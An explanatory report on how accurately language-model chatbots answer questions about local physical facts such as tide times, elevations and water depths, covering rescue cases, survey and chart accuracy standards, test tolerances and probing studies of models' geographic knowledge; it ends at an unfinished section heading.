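# How Reliable Are Language Models on Local Physical Facts?

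## What is a local physical fact, and how can a chatbot answer a question about one?

A local physical fact is a statement about the physical state of one place, such as how high a pass is, how deep a channel is, or when the tide turns at a particular beach. Surveyors and hydrographers have long measured such facts and published them in maps, charts and tables, but many people now ask a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini instead. A chatbot uses a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which store whatever the model retains from that text. Some chatbots can also search the web or query a map before they reply, and a reader can't always tell from the reply whether they did.

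### Sully Island and Mount Shasta

Sully Island is a rocky outcrop off South Wales, joined to the mainland by a causeway that the sea covers as the tide rises. The difference between high and low water is roughly 50 feet, and the tide can come in over the causeway at up to eight miles an hour. Tangermann, in *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was*, describes two swimmers who ran into danger on their way back from the island and traces the trouble to a tide time from ChatGPT. "It said 9:30 am," one of them told the news site WalesOnline. They were trying to wade back shortly before the tide came in when Gordon Hadfield, who owns a restaurant on the shore, shouted at them through a megaphone to turn around.

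The 9:30 time was apparently wrong, but Tangermann does not give the true time of low water. The only indication of the size of the error is the swimmer's remark that conditions on the way back were "literally completely different". The sea there rises and falls about twice a day, so the time could have been off by up to about six hours. Tangermann also does not report whether ChatGPT had searched the web, which matters because different faults would need different fixes. The model may have produced a plausible time from its weights, or it may have found a real tide table and used the wrong port, the wrong day, or Greenwich Mean Time instead of British Summer Time.

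The Mount Shasta case is better documented, but its cause is less clear. On August 30, 2026, three novice climbers left their camp on the Californian volcano at 3 a.m. and reached the summit at 7 p.m. They came down in the dark, strayed into Mud Creek Canyon and spent the night there before rangers found them. They had planned the trip with Gemini. According to the sheriff's statement in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), Gemini advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required". The climbers also told rangers that Gemini had recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats "take too long to digest", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026).

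It is less clear whether Gemini also got the climb itself wrong. TechRadar's *Google Gemini error leaves California climbers stranded* reports that Gemini predicted eight hours to the peak, and Gibson, in *3 Climbers Rescued After Using AI To Help Summit Mount Shasta*, also blames it for the time estimate. But the sheriff's own words mention only a "planned 8 hour ascent", which could have been the climbers' plan. If they typed "eight hours" into the prompt, Gemini's packing list was for the trip they had described. ABC News does not report the prompts, the version of Gemini, or whether it searched the web.

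The physical facts of the route are easy to find. The U.S. Forest Service puts the Clear Creek trailhead, where the three set out, at 6,400 feet. They camped at 8,400 feet and the summit is at 14,179 feet, according to FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, which left 5,779 feet to climb. Doing that in eight hours would have required about 720 feet an hour, and the group managed half that. The eight-hour estimate was wrong about the climbers' pace more than about the mountain. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that "It wasn't terrible information", and he partly blamed the group's "poor mountain sense". They reached the top seven hours after the recommended turnaround time, and the phone they were navigating with died on the way down.

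Cases like these show that a bad answer can contribute to harm, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Reporters hear about answers that lead to rescues, while nobody counts the correct tide times or the wrong ones that no one acted on. The size of the harm is also a poor guide to the size of the error. Meyers's harshest criticism in 2026 was of an AI-generated map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain, according to *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026). The visitor carrying it was at a trailhead and needed no rescue. Peterson also mentions a 16-year-old whom a helicopter crew lifted off a ledge in British Columbia after he had planned with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He had also used Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, so it's hard to know how much the chatbot contributed to his needing rescue.

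People also get into trouble at Sully Island without using a chatbot. Tangermann notes that fast-rising tides catch visitors out there in summer, and photographs from the RNLI, the British lifeboat charity, show warning signs at the island. Even knowing the correct time of the tide may not be enough, because its height matters as much. Bro Radio's *Sully Island visitors caught out by high tide* reports that a lifeboat had to fetch two women who, according to the local lifeboat manager, "did everything we would usually advise". They had overlooked the height of that day's tide.

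Rescue totals don't supply the missing error rate either. The share of Grand Teton National Park visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, the park's superintendent told Peterson. Over the same period, Mount Shasta was heading for an average year of around a dozen rescues. Wyoming's search and rescue teams had taken 312 calls by late October 2026, against 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024. Peterson reads the Wyoming figures as a fall, though they compare part of a year with whole ones. At the same pace, 2026 would end near 385, below 2025 and about level with 2024. Such totals also depend on weather, injuries and the number of people outdoors, as well as on bad information. To measure an error rate, a tester has to fix a set of questions in advance and score each answer against reference data, meaning the survey, map or dataset that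 the tester treats as correct.

### How fast the fact changes

A model's weights don't change until the developer trains it again, so an answer from the weights is always about the past. How much that matters depends on how quickly the fact changes.

Elevation changes very little. Barring an eruption or quarrying, the Clear Creek trailhead will stay at about 6,400 feet for as long as people use today's chatbots, so a model that learned the correct figure can keep giving it without an update.

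A channel's depth changes over months and years as silt settles, storms shift sandbanks and dredgers dig them out. Flood zones change on a similar scale, partly because rivers and coasts change and partly because agencies redraw the maps when they have better data. These facts seem the riskiest for a chatbot to recall from memory, because a depth that was right five years ago looks no different from a current one.

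Tides, snow cover and wildfires all change by the hour, but some can be predicted further ahead than others. Tides follow the Moon and the Sun, so hydrographic offices can compute them well in advance. The UK Hydrographic Office publishes tide times for the next seven days at over 700 ports, according to OS Maps' *Tide Times Explained*, so the two swimmers could almost certainly have found a free official prediction for a port near Sully. Bangor University's *Research reveals major gaps in tidal knowledge* (2025) reports that only 24% of the public can interpret a tide timetable correctly, which may be part of a chatbot's appeal.

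Snow and fire have no such timetable, so someone has to go and look, or read an instrument. Still, there are often related facts that change more slowly. Tangermann mentions two hikers near Vancouver who reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice and ran into spring snow in flat-soled sneakers. They could have learned that morning's snow depth only from a current report. But high ground there regularly keeps its snow into spring, and a model could in principle supply that fact from training alone.

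### What the question leaves out

"How deep is the water at this point?" sounds like a complete question. It isn't, and the gaps matter for every kind of chatbot.

"This point" needs coordinates, usually a latitude (degrees north or south of the equator) and a longitude (degrees east or west of the Greenwich meridian). One degree of latitude covers about 111 kilometres, so a change of one in the fourth decimal place of latitude moves the point about 11 metres. Rounding coordinates to two decimals can move it more than half a kilometre, enough to put it on a mudbank instead of in a shipping channel. If the user gives a place name instead, a program has to convert it to coordinates, which is called geocoding, and a single pair of numbers represents a whole harbour or island.

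The data also have a resolution, the size of the smallest area that gets its own value. Many depth datasets are grids. Suppose the cells are 400 metres wide, and a channel 80 metres wide and 12 metres deep runs straight across one of them, through flats covered by 1 metre of water. The channel fills a fifth of the cell. If the grid stores averages, the cell's value is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 metres, which is the depth of neither the flats nor the channel floor. A digital elevation model, the equivalent grid for heights on land, can lose a narrow gully or a flood bank in the same way. Smaller cells help only if the surveyors took enough measurements to fill them.

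Answering "how deep" requires a vertical datum, the zero level from which a height or depth is measured. Land maps usually give heights above a level close to mean sea level. Nautical charts give depths below a low-water level, so the water is normally at least as deep as the chart shows. On British charts that level is approximately the lowest astronomical tide, which is the lowest level the sea should reach under the pull of the Moon and Sun in average weather.

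Suppose a patch of seabed lies 2 metres below the lowest astronomical tide, on a coast where mean sea level is 6 metres above that tide. Its depth is 2 metres on a chart that measures from the lowest astronomical tide, and 8 metres when measured from mean sea level. When the tide is 4.5 metres above the chart's zero, the water is 6.5 metres deep. All three depths are correct, but a skipper whose boat needs 3 metres of water could run aground there at low tide after mistaking the 8 metres for the low-water depth.

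Heights on land have the same problem. FOX Weather gives two elevations for Mount Shasta in one article, 14,179 feet and 14,163 feet, without explanation. A new survey, a different datum or a typing error could each have contributed to the 16-foot gap. Readers can't tell which from the numbers alone, but they could from metadata, the record attached to a dataset that lists its source, date, accuracy and limits.

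### Three routes to an answer

A text-only model answers from its weights, with no search, image, map or other tool. Given the question and a pair of coordinates, it splits the text into short pieces called tokens, computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one and repeats, without ever looking up the location. If its training text repeated the depth of a famous harbour channel often enough, the right figure may well be the most probable one. For an unnamed patch of seabed, no one may ever have written a sentence stating the depth. The model can still produce a number, because a number normally follows such a question, and the number will probably be typical of that sort of coast. Its datum and date are whatever the training text used, often a mixture. Abstention would be better here, meaning that the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or the data.

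Tangermann quotes Rayid Ghani, a machine-learning professor, whose general complaint about chatbots is, "It just knows words." That is a reasonable description of recall, but it fits less well when the software around the model has fetched data for the question. The reply can then be a grounded answer, meaning one based on that data.

With text retrieval, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine and copies promising passages into the model's input, and the model composes its reply from them. For the depth question, it might find a harbour authority's notice that dredgers keep the approach channel at 7 metres below the chart's zero. This is much better than recall, because the figure has a source, a datum and perhaps a date. But the notice describes the channel, and the user's point may be 50 metres outside it. Few web pages list depths by coordinates, so in open water the search may return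 nothing useful, and the model may then supply a figure from its weights without saying so. Text retrieval works much better for tide times, because hydrographic offices already publish them as text, port by port and day by day. The chatbot still has to pick the right port and row and give the time in the right time zone.

The last route is to query spatial data through a map tool, a program that the model can call to look up or compute something from the data. The tool often runs on a geographic information system (GIS), software that stores, analyses and displays data tied to positions on the Earth. The model passes the coordinates to the tool, which finds the grid cell or the nearest measured depth and returns, say, 2 metres, ideally with the datum and the survey date. A second call fetches the height of the tide for that hour, 4.5 metres. The model adds the two and reports 6.5 metres.

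When the model uses a tool, the depth comes from a survey, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has written about the spot. The model has to choose the tool, send the right point, and handle the units and datums correctly. The quality of the tool's data limits how much it can help. The 400-metre grid above will return 3.2 metres for the middle of a 12-metre channel, however good the model is.

A single reply can combine these routes. A model might take a harbour's coordinates from memory and use them to query a depth grid. If the coordinates are a kilometre off, the tool will return a surveyed depth for the wrong piece of sea, and the reply may even cite the survey.

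## How accurate are the maps that a model's answer is checked against?

Even when a model looks up the right piece of sea, the survey of it contains errors. Suppose a chart gives a depth of 10 metres and a chatbot answers 11. If the charted depth could be off by more than a metre, a tester can't tell whether the chatbot is wrong. So the tester has to find out how accurate the map is before scoring any answers, and map makers have fairly elaborate ways of recording that.

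Nobody knows the exact height of a hill. Surveyors can only compare one measurement with a better one, and they call the difference the error. The American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing, a professional body for people who map from aircraft and satellites, writes in its current accuracy standard, "True errors can never be known" (ASPRS, 2024). A language model's measured error is likewise its difference from a map, so it also reflects the map's own error.

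### Six kinds of quality

ISO 19157-1, *Geographic information — Data quality* (2023), is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for describing the quality of maps and other data tied to places on the Earth. It divides quality into six elements, and position is only one of them.

Completeness errors are features that a map leaves out or wrongly keeps. For example, a chart can lack a wreck, or still show one that salvors raised years ago. Logical consistency errors are contradictions within the data, such as a river that runs uphill or a 100-metre contour that crosses a 120-metre one. Positional accuracy covers both horizontal and vertical errors, such as a summit plotted 8 metres too far east or 30 centimetres too high.

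Temporal quality covers dates and how current the data are. A sandbar surveyed in 2009 may be dated 2019 because someone converted the file that year. Thematic quality covers labels and other recorded attributes, so marking a peat bog as dry grassland is a thematic error even if the bog's outline is accurate.

Metaquality differs from the others because it describes the quality information rather than the data. ISO's *Geographic information — Data quality* (2022), the final draft of the same standard, defines it as "information describing the quality of data quality". Suppose a dataset has a stated height error of 15 centimetres. That figure deserves much more trust if a surveyor derived it from 200 checks spread over the whole area than if it came from five along one road.

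A map's completeness probably matters more for chatbots than it seems. A chatbot can reliably answer "no" to "Are there any rocks in this bay?" only if someone has searched the whole bay. A map that shows no rocks is weak evidence that there are none until the user knows how thorough the search was.

The ISO standard sets no minimum quality. A producer can comply fully while describing a depth grid with 5-metre errors, and the user then decides whether that is accurate enough. The standard calls the threshold for acceptable quality a "conformance quality level", which can be based on either the producer's specification or the user's needs.

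Producers put these descriptions in the dataset's metadata, which has a separate ISO standard, ISO 19115. A record in that format gives the area, the dates, the coordinate system and the lineage, meaning the sources and processing steps behind the data. It can also include quality results, each with its element, measure, evaluation method and value.

A record in the French data catalogue PIGMA describes seabed depths near Gibraltar. It files them under "Sea-floor depth (below mean sea level)" and lists a completeness measure called "Horizontal Spatial Coverage". Readers can see that the depths are measured from mean sea level, so they shouldn't compare them directly with those on a nautical chart.

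Not all producers fill in the metadata fields dedicated to quality. According to AusSeabed's *Quality assurance*, a page from Australia's seabed-mapping programme, producers can mention quality in the abstract or the lineage, although the ISO 19115 quality fields let them document precision and accuracy more fully. A program searching for an error figure may miss one in an abstract that a person could easily read.

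### Bias and RMSE

Surveyors mainly use two numbers to report height errors, and researchers use the same two for language models. In an invented example, a model gives heights for five hills, and its answers differ from the survey by +2, −1, +3, 0 and +6 metres, where plus means too high.

Bias is the average signed error:

bias = (1/n) × Σ (answer − reference)

= (2 − 1 + 3 + 0 + 6) / 5 = 10 / 5 = +2 metres

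The model's answers are 2 metres too high on average. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average, so a model that was 50 metres too high on one hill and 50 metres too low on the next would have an average error, or bias, of zero.

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) avoids the cancelling. It squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (answer − reference)²]

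= √[(4 + 1 + 9 + 0 + 36) / 5] = √10 ≈ 3.2 metres

The +6 error supplies 36 of the 50 squared metres, which is why RMSE is sensitive to large misses. If that error were +60 instead, RMSE would rise to about 27 metres, even though the other four answers and the median error of +2 would stay the same. Language models sometimes produce one wild number, and readers can't tell from RMSE alone whether a model did that or gave mediocre answers throughout. ASPRS asks surveyors to report the median, the standard deviation and the largest and smallest errors alongside RMSE.

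Bias is often easier to fix than the rest of the error. Subtracting 2 metres from each of the five answers leaves errors of 0, −3, +1, −2 and +4 and lowers the RMSE to about 2.4 metres. In real data, a steady offset like this often comes from a wrong vertical datum. ASPRS recommends keeping the bias below a quarter of the project's target RMSE. If it's larger, the producer should look for the cause and report the findings in the metadata. With a target of 3.2 metres, the invented model would fail this check, because its 2-metre bias is over 60% of the target.

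### How surveyors test an elevation model

Many elevation models now come from lidar, in which an aircraft fires laser pulses at the ground and times the reflections. To test an elevation model under the ASPRS standard, a surveyor chooses checkpoints and measures their heights by a method at least twice as accurate as the model needs to be. The surveyor reads the elevation model's height at the same coordinates, interpolating between neighbouring values where needed, and subtracts one height from the other. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) of those differences is the main measure of the elevation model's accuracy.

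ASPRS requires at least 30 checkpoints, up from 20 in the previous edition. It describes the old minimum as a leftover from map standards of 1947 and justifies the new one with the Central Limit Theorem, which says that the averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. But 30 is not a threshold in the theorem, so the new minimum is also a rule of thumb. If the errors themselves follow a bell curve, an RMSE calculated from 30 checkpoints is typically within about 13% of the true value. With 120 checkpoints, the most that ASPRS asks for on a large project, it is typically within about 6%. Many tests of chatbots split their questions by region and type of terrain, and a subgroup of a dozen places gives a very rough RMSE.

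ASPRS treats any difference of more than three times the target RMSE as a blunder, and the producer has to investigate and explain it rather than simply throw it out.

The checkpoints have errors too, and the current edition includes them in the reported accuracy:

reported RMSE = √(fit to checkpoints² + checkpoint error²)

A fit of 5 centimetres and a checkpoint error of 2 centimetres give √(25 + 4) ≈ 5.4 centimetres. If the two kinds of error are independent, the differences at the checkpoints already contain the surveyor's error, and subtracting its square would give a better estimate of the elevation model's own accuracy. ASPRS adds it instead so that users don't underestimate the uncertainty.

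In the final report, "tested to meet" an accuracy class means that someone compared the data with independent checkpoints, while "produced to meet" means that the producer followed established procedures and expects the data to be that accurate. If the tester used fewer than 30 checkpoints, the prescribed statement gives the number with "ONLY" in capitals before it.

An accuracy statement doesn't make it obvious where the checkpoints were. ASPRS wants them on flat or gently sloping open ground, preferably at least 3 metres from any abrupt change in height, because on a steep slope a small sideways error turns into a height error, and the test would confuse the two. So an RMSE of 10 centimetres describes the data's accuracy on open, gentle ground. If a hiker asks about a gully or a crag, the data there may never have been tested.

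### Why heights are worse under trees

ASPRS has testers report accuracy separately for open and vegetated ground. Branches and leaves keep many of the laser pulses from reaching the soil. Software has to work out which reflections came from the ground and which from brush, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Even a pulse that gets through may bounce off grass or leaf litter, while the surveyor measures the soil beneath. Plants also grow and litter moves between the flight and the survey.

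Satellite positioning also works poorly under dense trees, so checkpoints there are less accurate than those in a field, and part of the extra error measured under vegetation comes from the checkpoints themselves. ASPRS no longer sets a pass mark for vegetated ground. Producers only have to test the accuracy there and report the result. An elevation model can therefore pass because it is accurate over car parks and short grass, even if its forest heights are much worse.

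USGS's *adopt updated accuracy standards* shows that the U.S. Geological Survey's (USGS) 2023 lidar specification required 95% of errors to be within 19.6 centimetres on open ground and within 30 centimetres under vegetation, for two of its main quality levels. The same page updates the specification to refer to the 2024 edition of the ASPRS standards. Where vegetation is too dense for reliable heights, ASPRS recommends that producers outline the area in the metadata as low-confidence. A tester could use those outlines to leave out questions that the data can't settle.

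### Zones of confidence at sea

Chart makers face a harder problem, because they can't see the seabed and much of the data is old. National hydrographic offices agree on standards through the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which grades depth data by zone of confidence. The grades run from A1, the best, down to D, with U for data that nobody has assessed. IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2023) defines them as follows. (CATZOC is the usual abbreviation for the grade.)

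| Grade | Position error | Depth error | Depth error at 10 m | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.50 m + 1% of depth | 0.6 m | Full, with significant features found and measured |
| A2 | 20 m | 1.00 m + 2% of depth | 1.2 m | Full, with significant features found and measured |
| B | 50 m | 1.00 m + 2% of depth | 1.2 m | Not full; uncharted hazards not expected but possible |
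| C | 500 m | 2.00 m + 5% of depth | 2.5 m | Not full; depth anomalies may occur |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | More than 2.5 m | Not full; large depth anomalies may occur |
| U | Unassessed | Unassessed | Unknown | Unassessed |

The error figures are 95% limits, so about one depth in twenty could be further out. They include mistakes from drawing the chart as well as from the survey. The guidelines mistakenly give two figures for the A1 position error, 5 metres plus 1% of depth in one table and 5 metres plus 5% in another. The *Zones of Confidence (ZOC) Table* from Kartverket, the Norwegian mapping authority, gives 5%.

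For a charted depth of 10 metres, the A1 error is 0.50 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.6 metres, so the real depth is probably between 9.4 and 10.6 metres. For A2 and B, the error is 1.00 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2 metres, which gives a range of 8.8 to 11.2 metres. For C, it is 2.00 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 metres, which gives 7.5 to 12.5 metres. In a D area, the error is larger than in a C area and has no stated upper limit.

The position error can matter more than the depth error. Suppose the seabed falls 1 metre in every 20. A depth in a B area may be 50 metres from its charted position, and a 50-metre shift down that slope changes the depth by 2.5 metres, about twice the stated depth error. In a C area the shift could be 500 metres, which may reach the far side of the channel.

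A2 and B have the same depth error, but they differ in position accuracy and in whether anyone searched the whole seabed. A tester who looked only at the depth error would treat them as equally good. That error applies only to the depths on the chart, not to the seabed between them.

A survey can measure depth accurately enough for an A1 rating and still get a lower one. Order 1b, one of the classes in the IHO's survey standards, allows a depth error of √(0.5² + (0.013 × 10)²) ≈ 0.52 metres in 10 metres of water, which is within the A1 limit of 0.6 metres. But an Order 1b survey has to cover only 5% of the seabed, so the IHO's conversion tables put it no higher than B.

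A pinnacle of rock that rises 4 metres from a seabed 10 metres deep could go undetected between two lines of an Order 1b survey. The soundings on both sides would be correct to within about half a metre, but the water over the rock would be only 6 metres deep. A ship that needs 7 metres would hit it, even if the skipper had allowed 2 metres for errors in the soundings.

Even a survey with full coverage can leave objects off the chart. In water shallower than 40 metres, the IHO counts a feature as significant only if it rises more than 2 metres above the charted depth, so a boulder 1.5 metres high could sit in an A1 area without appearing on the chart. The IHO also warns that no survey can guarantee finding every feature, and that new obstacles may have appeared since the survey.

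### What the new chart format records

Electronic charts have long used a format called S-57, which gives each area of seabed a single letter grade. Its successor, S-101, keeps the grades and adds separate fields for the factors that the letter combines. IHO's *Data Classification and Encoding Guide* (2024) gives the detailed rules. The Australian Hydrographic Office's *Encoding Guidance for QualityofBathymetricData Features* (2024) reproduces the list of fields and proposes some changes to the rules.

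An S-101 chart records whether surveyors covered the full seafloor, whether they could detect significant features, how small a feature they could detect, and whether they measured the least depth over what they found. It also gives the survey dates and figures for position and depth error. Data quality can be recorded separately for different depths. In the AHO's example, surveyors have dragged a mechanical sweep through the top 5 metres of water, but older ships had only sounded the seabed below, so the data are excellent for a boat that needs less than 5 metres of water and poorer for one that needs more.

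The format also has a field for how likely the seabed is to change. An office can choose "extreme event", two kinds of "likely to change" (with or without significant shoaling) or "unlikely to change", or mark the area as unassessed. Where the seabed shifts, the office can attach dates to the grades, so that an area drops from B to C, for example, after a few years without a new survey.

This is an improvement for software. A map tool can check a yes/no field for full coverage before it passes on a depth, which is much easier than working out what "B" implies. But the fields are accurate only if offices enter the right values. According to IHO's guidelines, when an office converts an S-57 chart, the default value for seabed change is "unlikely to change", and the office should enter the correct value itself. If it doesn't, a sandbank that nobody has assessed will look stable. IHO's *DQWG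 Report Paper* (2020) also records a worry from British representatives that when a remote area gets its first full survey, it is very hard to know whether the seabed changes, because there is nothing to compare it with.

### Missing, coarse and ignored grades

Records of survey quality are often poorer than the standards assume, at least at sea. The IHO guidelines summarise how 12 national offices grade surveys. Offices often lack the metadata to apply the criteria directly to older surveys, so they use rules based on a survey's age and technical methods, and these rules differ between countries. Going by the offices' own examples, a survey from 1955 would generally get a B in Norway, a C in France and a D in Japan. At a depth of 10 metres, a B means an error of up to 1.2 metres, a C means up to 2.5 metres, and a D means there is no upper limit, even though the surveys may have been equally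 good.

The letter grades are also coarse. Australia's office complains that C is "too wide", because it covers both careful old surveys whose coordinates nobody can convert accurately and depths that ships recorded while passing through. Finland merges A1 and A2. Only the Netherlands lowers grades as surveys get older, so elsewhere a B from decades ago normally remains a B. Several offices do lower grades for other reasons, such as natural disasters. Brazil derived about 80% of its electronic charts by digitising paper ones.

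Users don't necessarily understand the grades they do get. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* reports that the more than 600 mariners who answered an IHO questionnaire didn't understand the zones of confidence well, didn't like them, and couldn't make adequate decisions with them. The article adds that the IHO's working group had rejected the zones for the S-101 chart format, but the finished version kept them. Admiralty (2023), a guide from the UK Hydrographic Office, says navigators needn't go back to paper charts where the electronic chart has a grade of C or worse, because both use the same data.

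This evidence covers only nautical charts, and it doesn't show what percentage of maps lack quality metadata. Land surveys, particularly recent lidar, may well be better documented. Still, if trained navigators struggle with quality grades, most people who ask a chatbot for a depth will probably never look for one. A text-only model normally doesn't give them a grade, and an agent with map tools can fetch the depth but leave out the metadata.

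### How close is close enough?

A test of local physical facts needs a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct. It is better to base the tolerance on the decision the answer is for than on a round number or a percentage, which testers often use. Someone wondering whether a pass will be colder than the valley can accept an elevation error of 50 metres, but a homeowner comparing a doorstep with the water level used for an official flood map may need the error to be within 20 centimetres. A percentage suits neither of them, because 1% of an elevation of 500 metres is 5 metres, which is stricter than the first person needs and too loose for the homeowner.

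A fair test for navigation would have a smaller tolerance for answers that are too deep than for answers that are too shallow. If the water is 10 metres deep, an answer of 8 metres might send a skipper on a needless detour, while an answer of 12 metres could put the ship aground.

The reference error then limits what the test can establish. If the tolerance is T and the map may be off by as much as R, an answer that differs from the map by less than T − R is within tolerance, and one that differs by more than T + R is outside it. For differences between those two values, the map can't show whether the answer is within tolerance.

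Suppose the tolerance is 1 metre and the charted depth is 10 metres. In an A1 area R is 0.6 metres, so a tester can safely accept answers from 9.6 to 10.4 metres and reject those below 8.4 or above 11.6. The tester can neither accept nor reject the chatbot's answer of 11 metres. In a C area R is 2.5 metres, which is larger than the tolerance, so the tester can't confirm any answer, even 10 metres, and can reject only answers more than 3.5 metres from the charted depth. A test that accepts only 10 metres in a C area tests whether the model memorised the chart.

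ASPRS requires surveyors' checkpoints to be at least twice as accurate as the product being checked. The same rule works well here, and by analogy the reference error should be no more than half the tolerance. For a 1-metre tolerance, that means at most 0.5 metres, and the error allowed under A1 is slightly more than that in 10 metres of water. *New ways of representing quality of bathymetric data for surface navigation*, an older IHO working paper, proposed a "Good" tier for data that could support clearances of about half a metre or less under a ship. It placed A1 in that tier, although the A1 limit alone is too loose for such clearances at a depth of 10 metres. Many A1 surveys are much more accurate than the limit requires, so a tester who wants tight scoring should look up the survey's actual error instead of relying on its rating.

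The IHO quotes 95% errors and ASPRS quotes RMSE, so their figures can't be compared directly. If errors follow a bell curve with no bias, the 95% error is 1.96 times the RMSE, so a lidar dataset with an RMSE of 10 centimetres has a 95% error of about 20 centimetres. Using the RMSE in the rule above instead of the 95% error would make the map look about twice as accurate as it is.

The tester can partly correct for the map's errors across a whole set of answers. If a model's answers differ from the map with an RMSE of 5 metres, and the map's own RMSE is 3 metres, then the model's is about √(25 − 9) = 4 metres. This works only if the model's errors are independent of the map's. A model that learned heights from the same map would share the map's errors and appear more accurate than it is.

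### A point is not a cell

The error figures above describe how well a map matches reality where surveyors checked it, but they leave out the detail that a coarse grid averages away. ASPRS warns that an elevation model can have a very small RMSE at its checkpoints even when its surface is too coarse to show terrain details.

The 400-metre cell described earlier has an average depth of 3.2 metres because it covers both a channel 12 metres deep and flats 1 metre deep. If a chatbot correctly answers 12 metres for the middle of the channel, it appears to be wrong by 8.8 metres, while an answer of 3.2 metres is scored as correct.

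Suppose a perfect model answers questions about random points in that cell. A fifth of its answers differ from the average by 8.8 metres and the rest by 2.2, so its RMSE is √(0.2 × 8.8² + 0.8 × 2.2²) = 4.4 metres. All of that error comes from comparing values at single points with the cell's average. Better measurements wouldn't reduce it, because the average is already exact.

The mismatch can also produce a bias. If a 90-metre cell is centred on the summit of a cone-shaped mountain with 30-degree sides, the cell's average height is about 20 metres below the summit. A model's correct answer for the summit height will therefore seem about 20 metres too high, and correct answers for other sharp peaks will also seem too high. Correct answers for valley floors will seem too low, because the cell average includes the slopes on either side.

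A tester can avoid this by checking answers about a point against measurements at that point, such as individual soundings or surveyed summits. If only a coarse grid is available, the tester can ask for the average over the cell, though few people want to know that. If the question is about a point, the tester should use only cells that finer data show to be nearly flat, or add the spread of heights within each cell to the reference error.

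## How much does a text-only model know about where places are?

Once the reference data are good enough, a tester can ask a model for the height or depth at a pair of coordinates. A text-only model then has to connect the coordinates with a place, which a map tool does automatically. If it mistakes a point in the Nepalese hills for one on the plains of northern India, what it has learned about Nepalese villages won't help.

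### How geography gets into text

Some text gives locations outright. Wikipedia articles about towns usually include coordinates, and databases of place names list millions of them. A model can learn a well-known town's coordinates the same way it learns the depth of a famous harbour channel, because the training text repeats them.

Text also contains a lot of geography that nobody meant to record. Writers mention neighbouring towns together, and they describe places in one region with the same currency, crops, rivers and politicians. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan found that a program could work out the approximate relative positions of cities from such word patterns alone. Language models pick up the same patterns as a by-product of training.

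Web text covers places very unevenly. Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, cite an estimate that only 18.7% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, can be tied to a location. Cities, rich areas and English-speaking areas are heavily overrepresented. Stillman and Kruspe, in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, note that models' outputs are also biased towards western and affluent countries.

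### Coordinates inside the model

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark examined whether Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, internally represents where places are. They gave the models place names and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Using some of the places, they fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations, and then tested it on the rest. The models never had to state coordinates themselves.

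*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that the probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on places around the world. R² is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for, so a perfect score is 1, and guessing the average coordinates for every place would score 0. Gurnee and Tegmark described what they found as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

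Barenholtz reran the test with static word vectors in place of a language model's activations. Each vector is a fixed list of 300 numbers that reflects which other words a word tends to appear near, and a name of several words gets the average of their vectors. These vectors still gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Using vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, raised the R² to 0.79. Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, reached about 0.9 on the same places.

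The individual words give an idea of how this works. Names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther west had vectors closer to those of American universities' names. These associations are too coarse to map places, but they can help distinguish British places from American ones.

The high R² is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that put every place at the average position for its country would score about 0.96, higher than Llama-2-7B. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's positions and the true ones was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Half of the probe's predictions were off by more than about 760 kilometres, farther than from Paris to Marseille.

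This evidence doesn't prove that models lack an internal map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does. Llama-2-7B is small and old, and larger models may order places within a country much better. The Wikipedia vectors also had an unfair advantage, because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article first. But the evidence from probes is weakest for positions within a country, which is what someone asking about a harbour needs.

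### Maps of land and water

A probe needs access to the inside of the network. An informal experiment in 2025 got a picture from the models' answers instead. The experimenter laid a grid over the globe, mostly with points 2 degrees apart, and asked a few dozen models about one point at a time, telling them to reply only "Land" or "Water". At that spacing a map takes about 180 × 90 = 16,200 questions. Where the software revealed the probability of each possible next word, the experimenter could give each point a shade:

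P(land) = p("Land") / [p("Land") + p("Water")]

If a model gave "Land" a probability of 60% and "Water" 20%, with other words making up the rest, the point's score was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, put land everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, the map showed smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and the largest models produced recognisable coastlines. The small models seem to have learned that nearby coordinates tend to get the same answer, which saves space. If they had simply memorised the coordinates of cities, their maps should have had specks of land around the big ones.

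Some readers of the experiment objected that training text contains many coordinate tables, so the maps may show only what the model retained from those tables. That's probably true, and it fits with the blobs. Another objection was that the method could understate what a model has learned, since people who can sketch a good map of the world might still do badly if someone read out latitudes and longitudes.

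Two degrees of latitude is about 222 kilometres, so a model could map every point correctly at that spacing and still put a particular beach on the wrong side of a bay.

### What GPSBench tests

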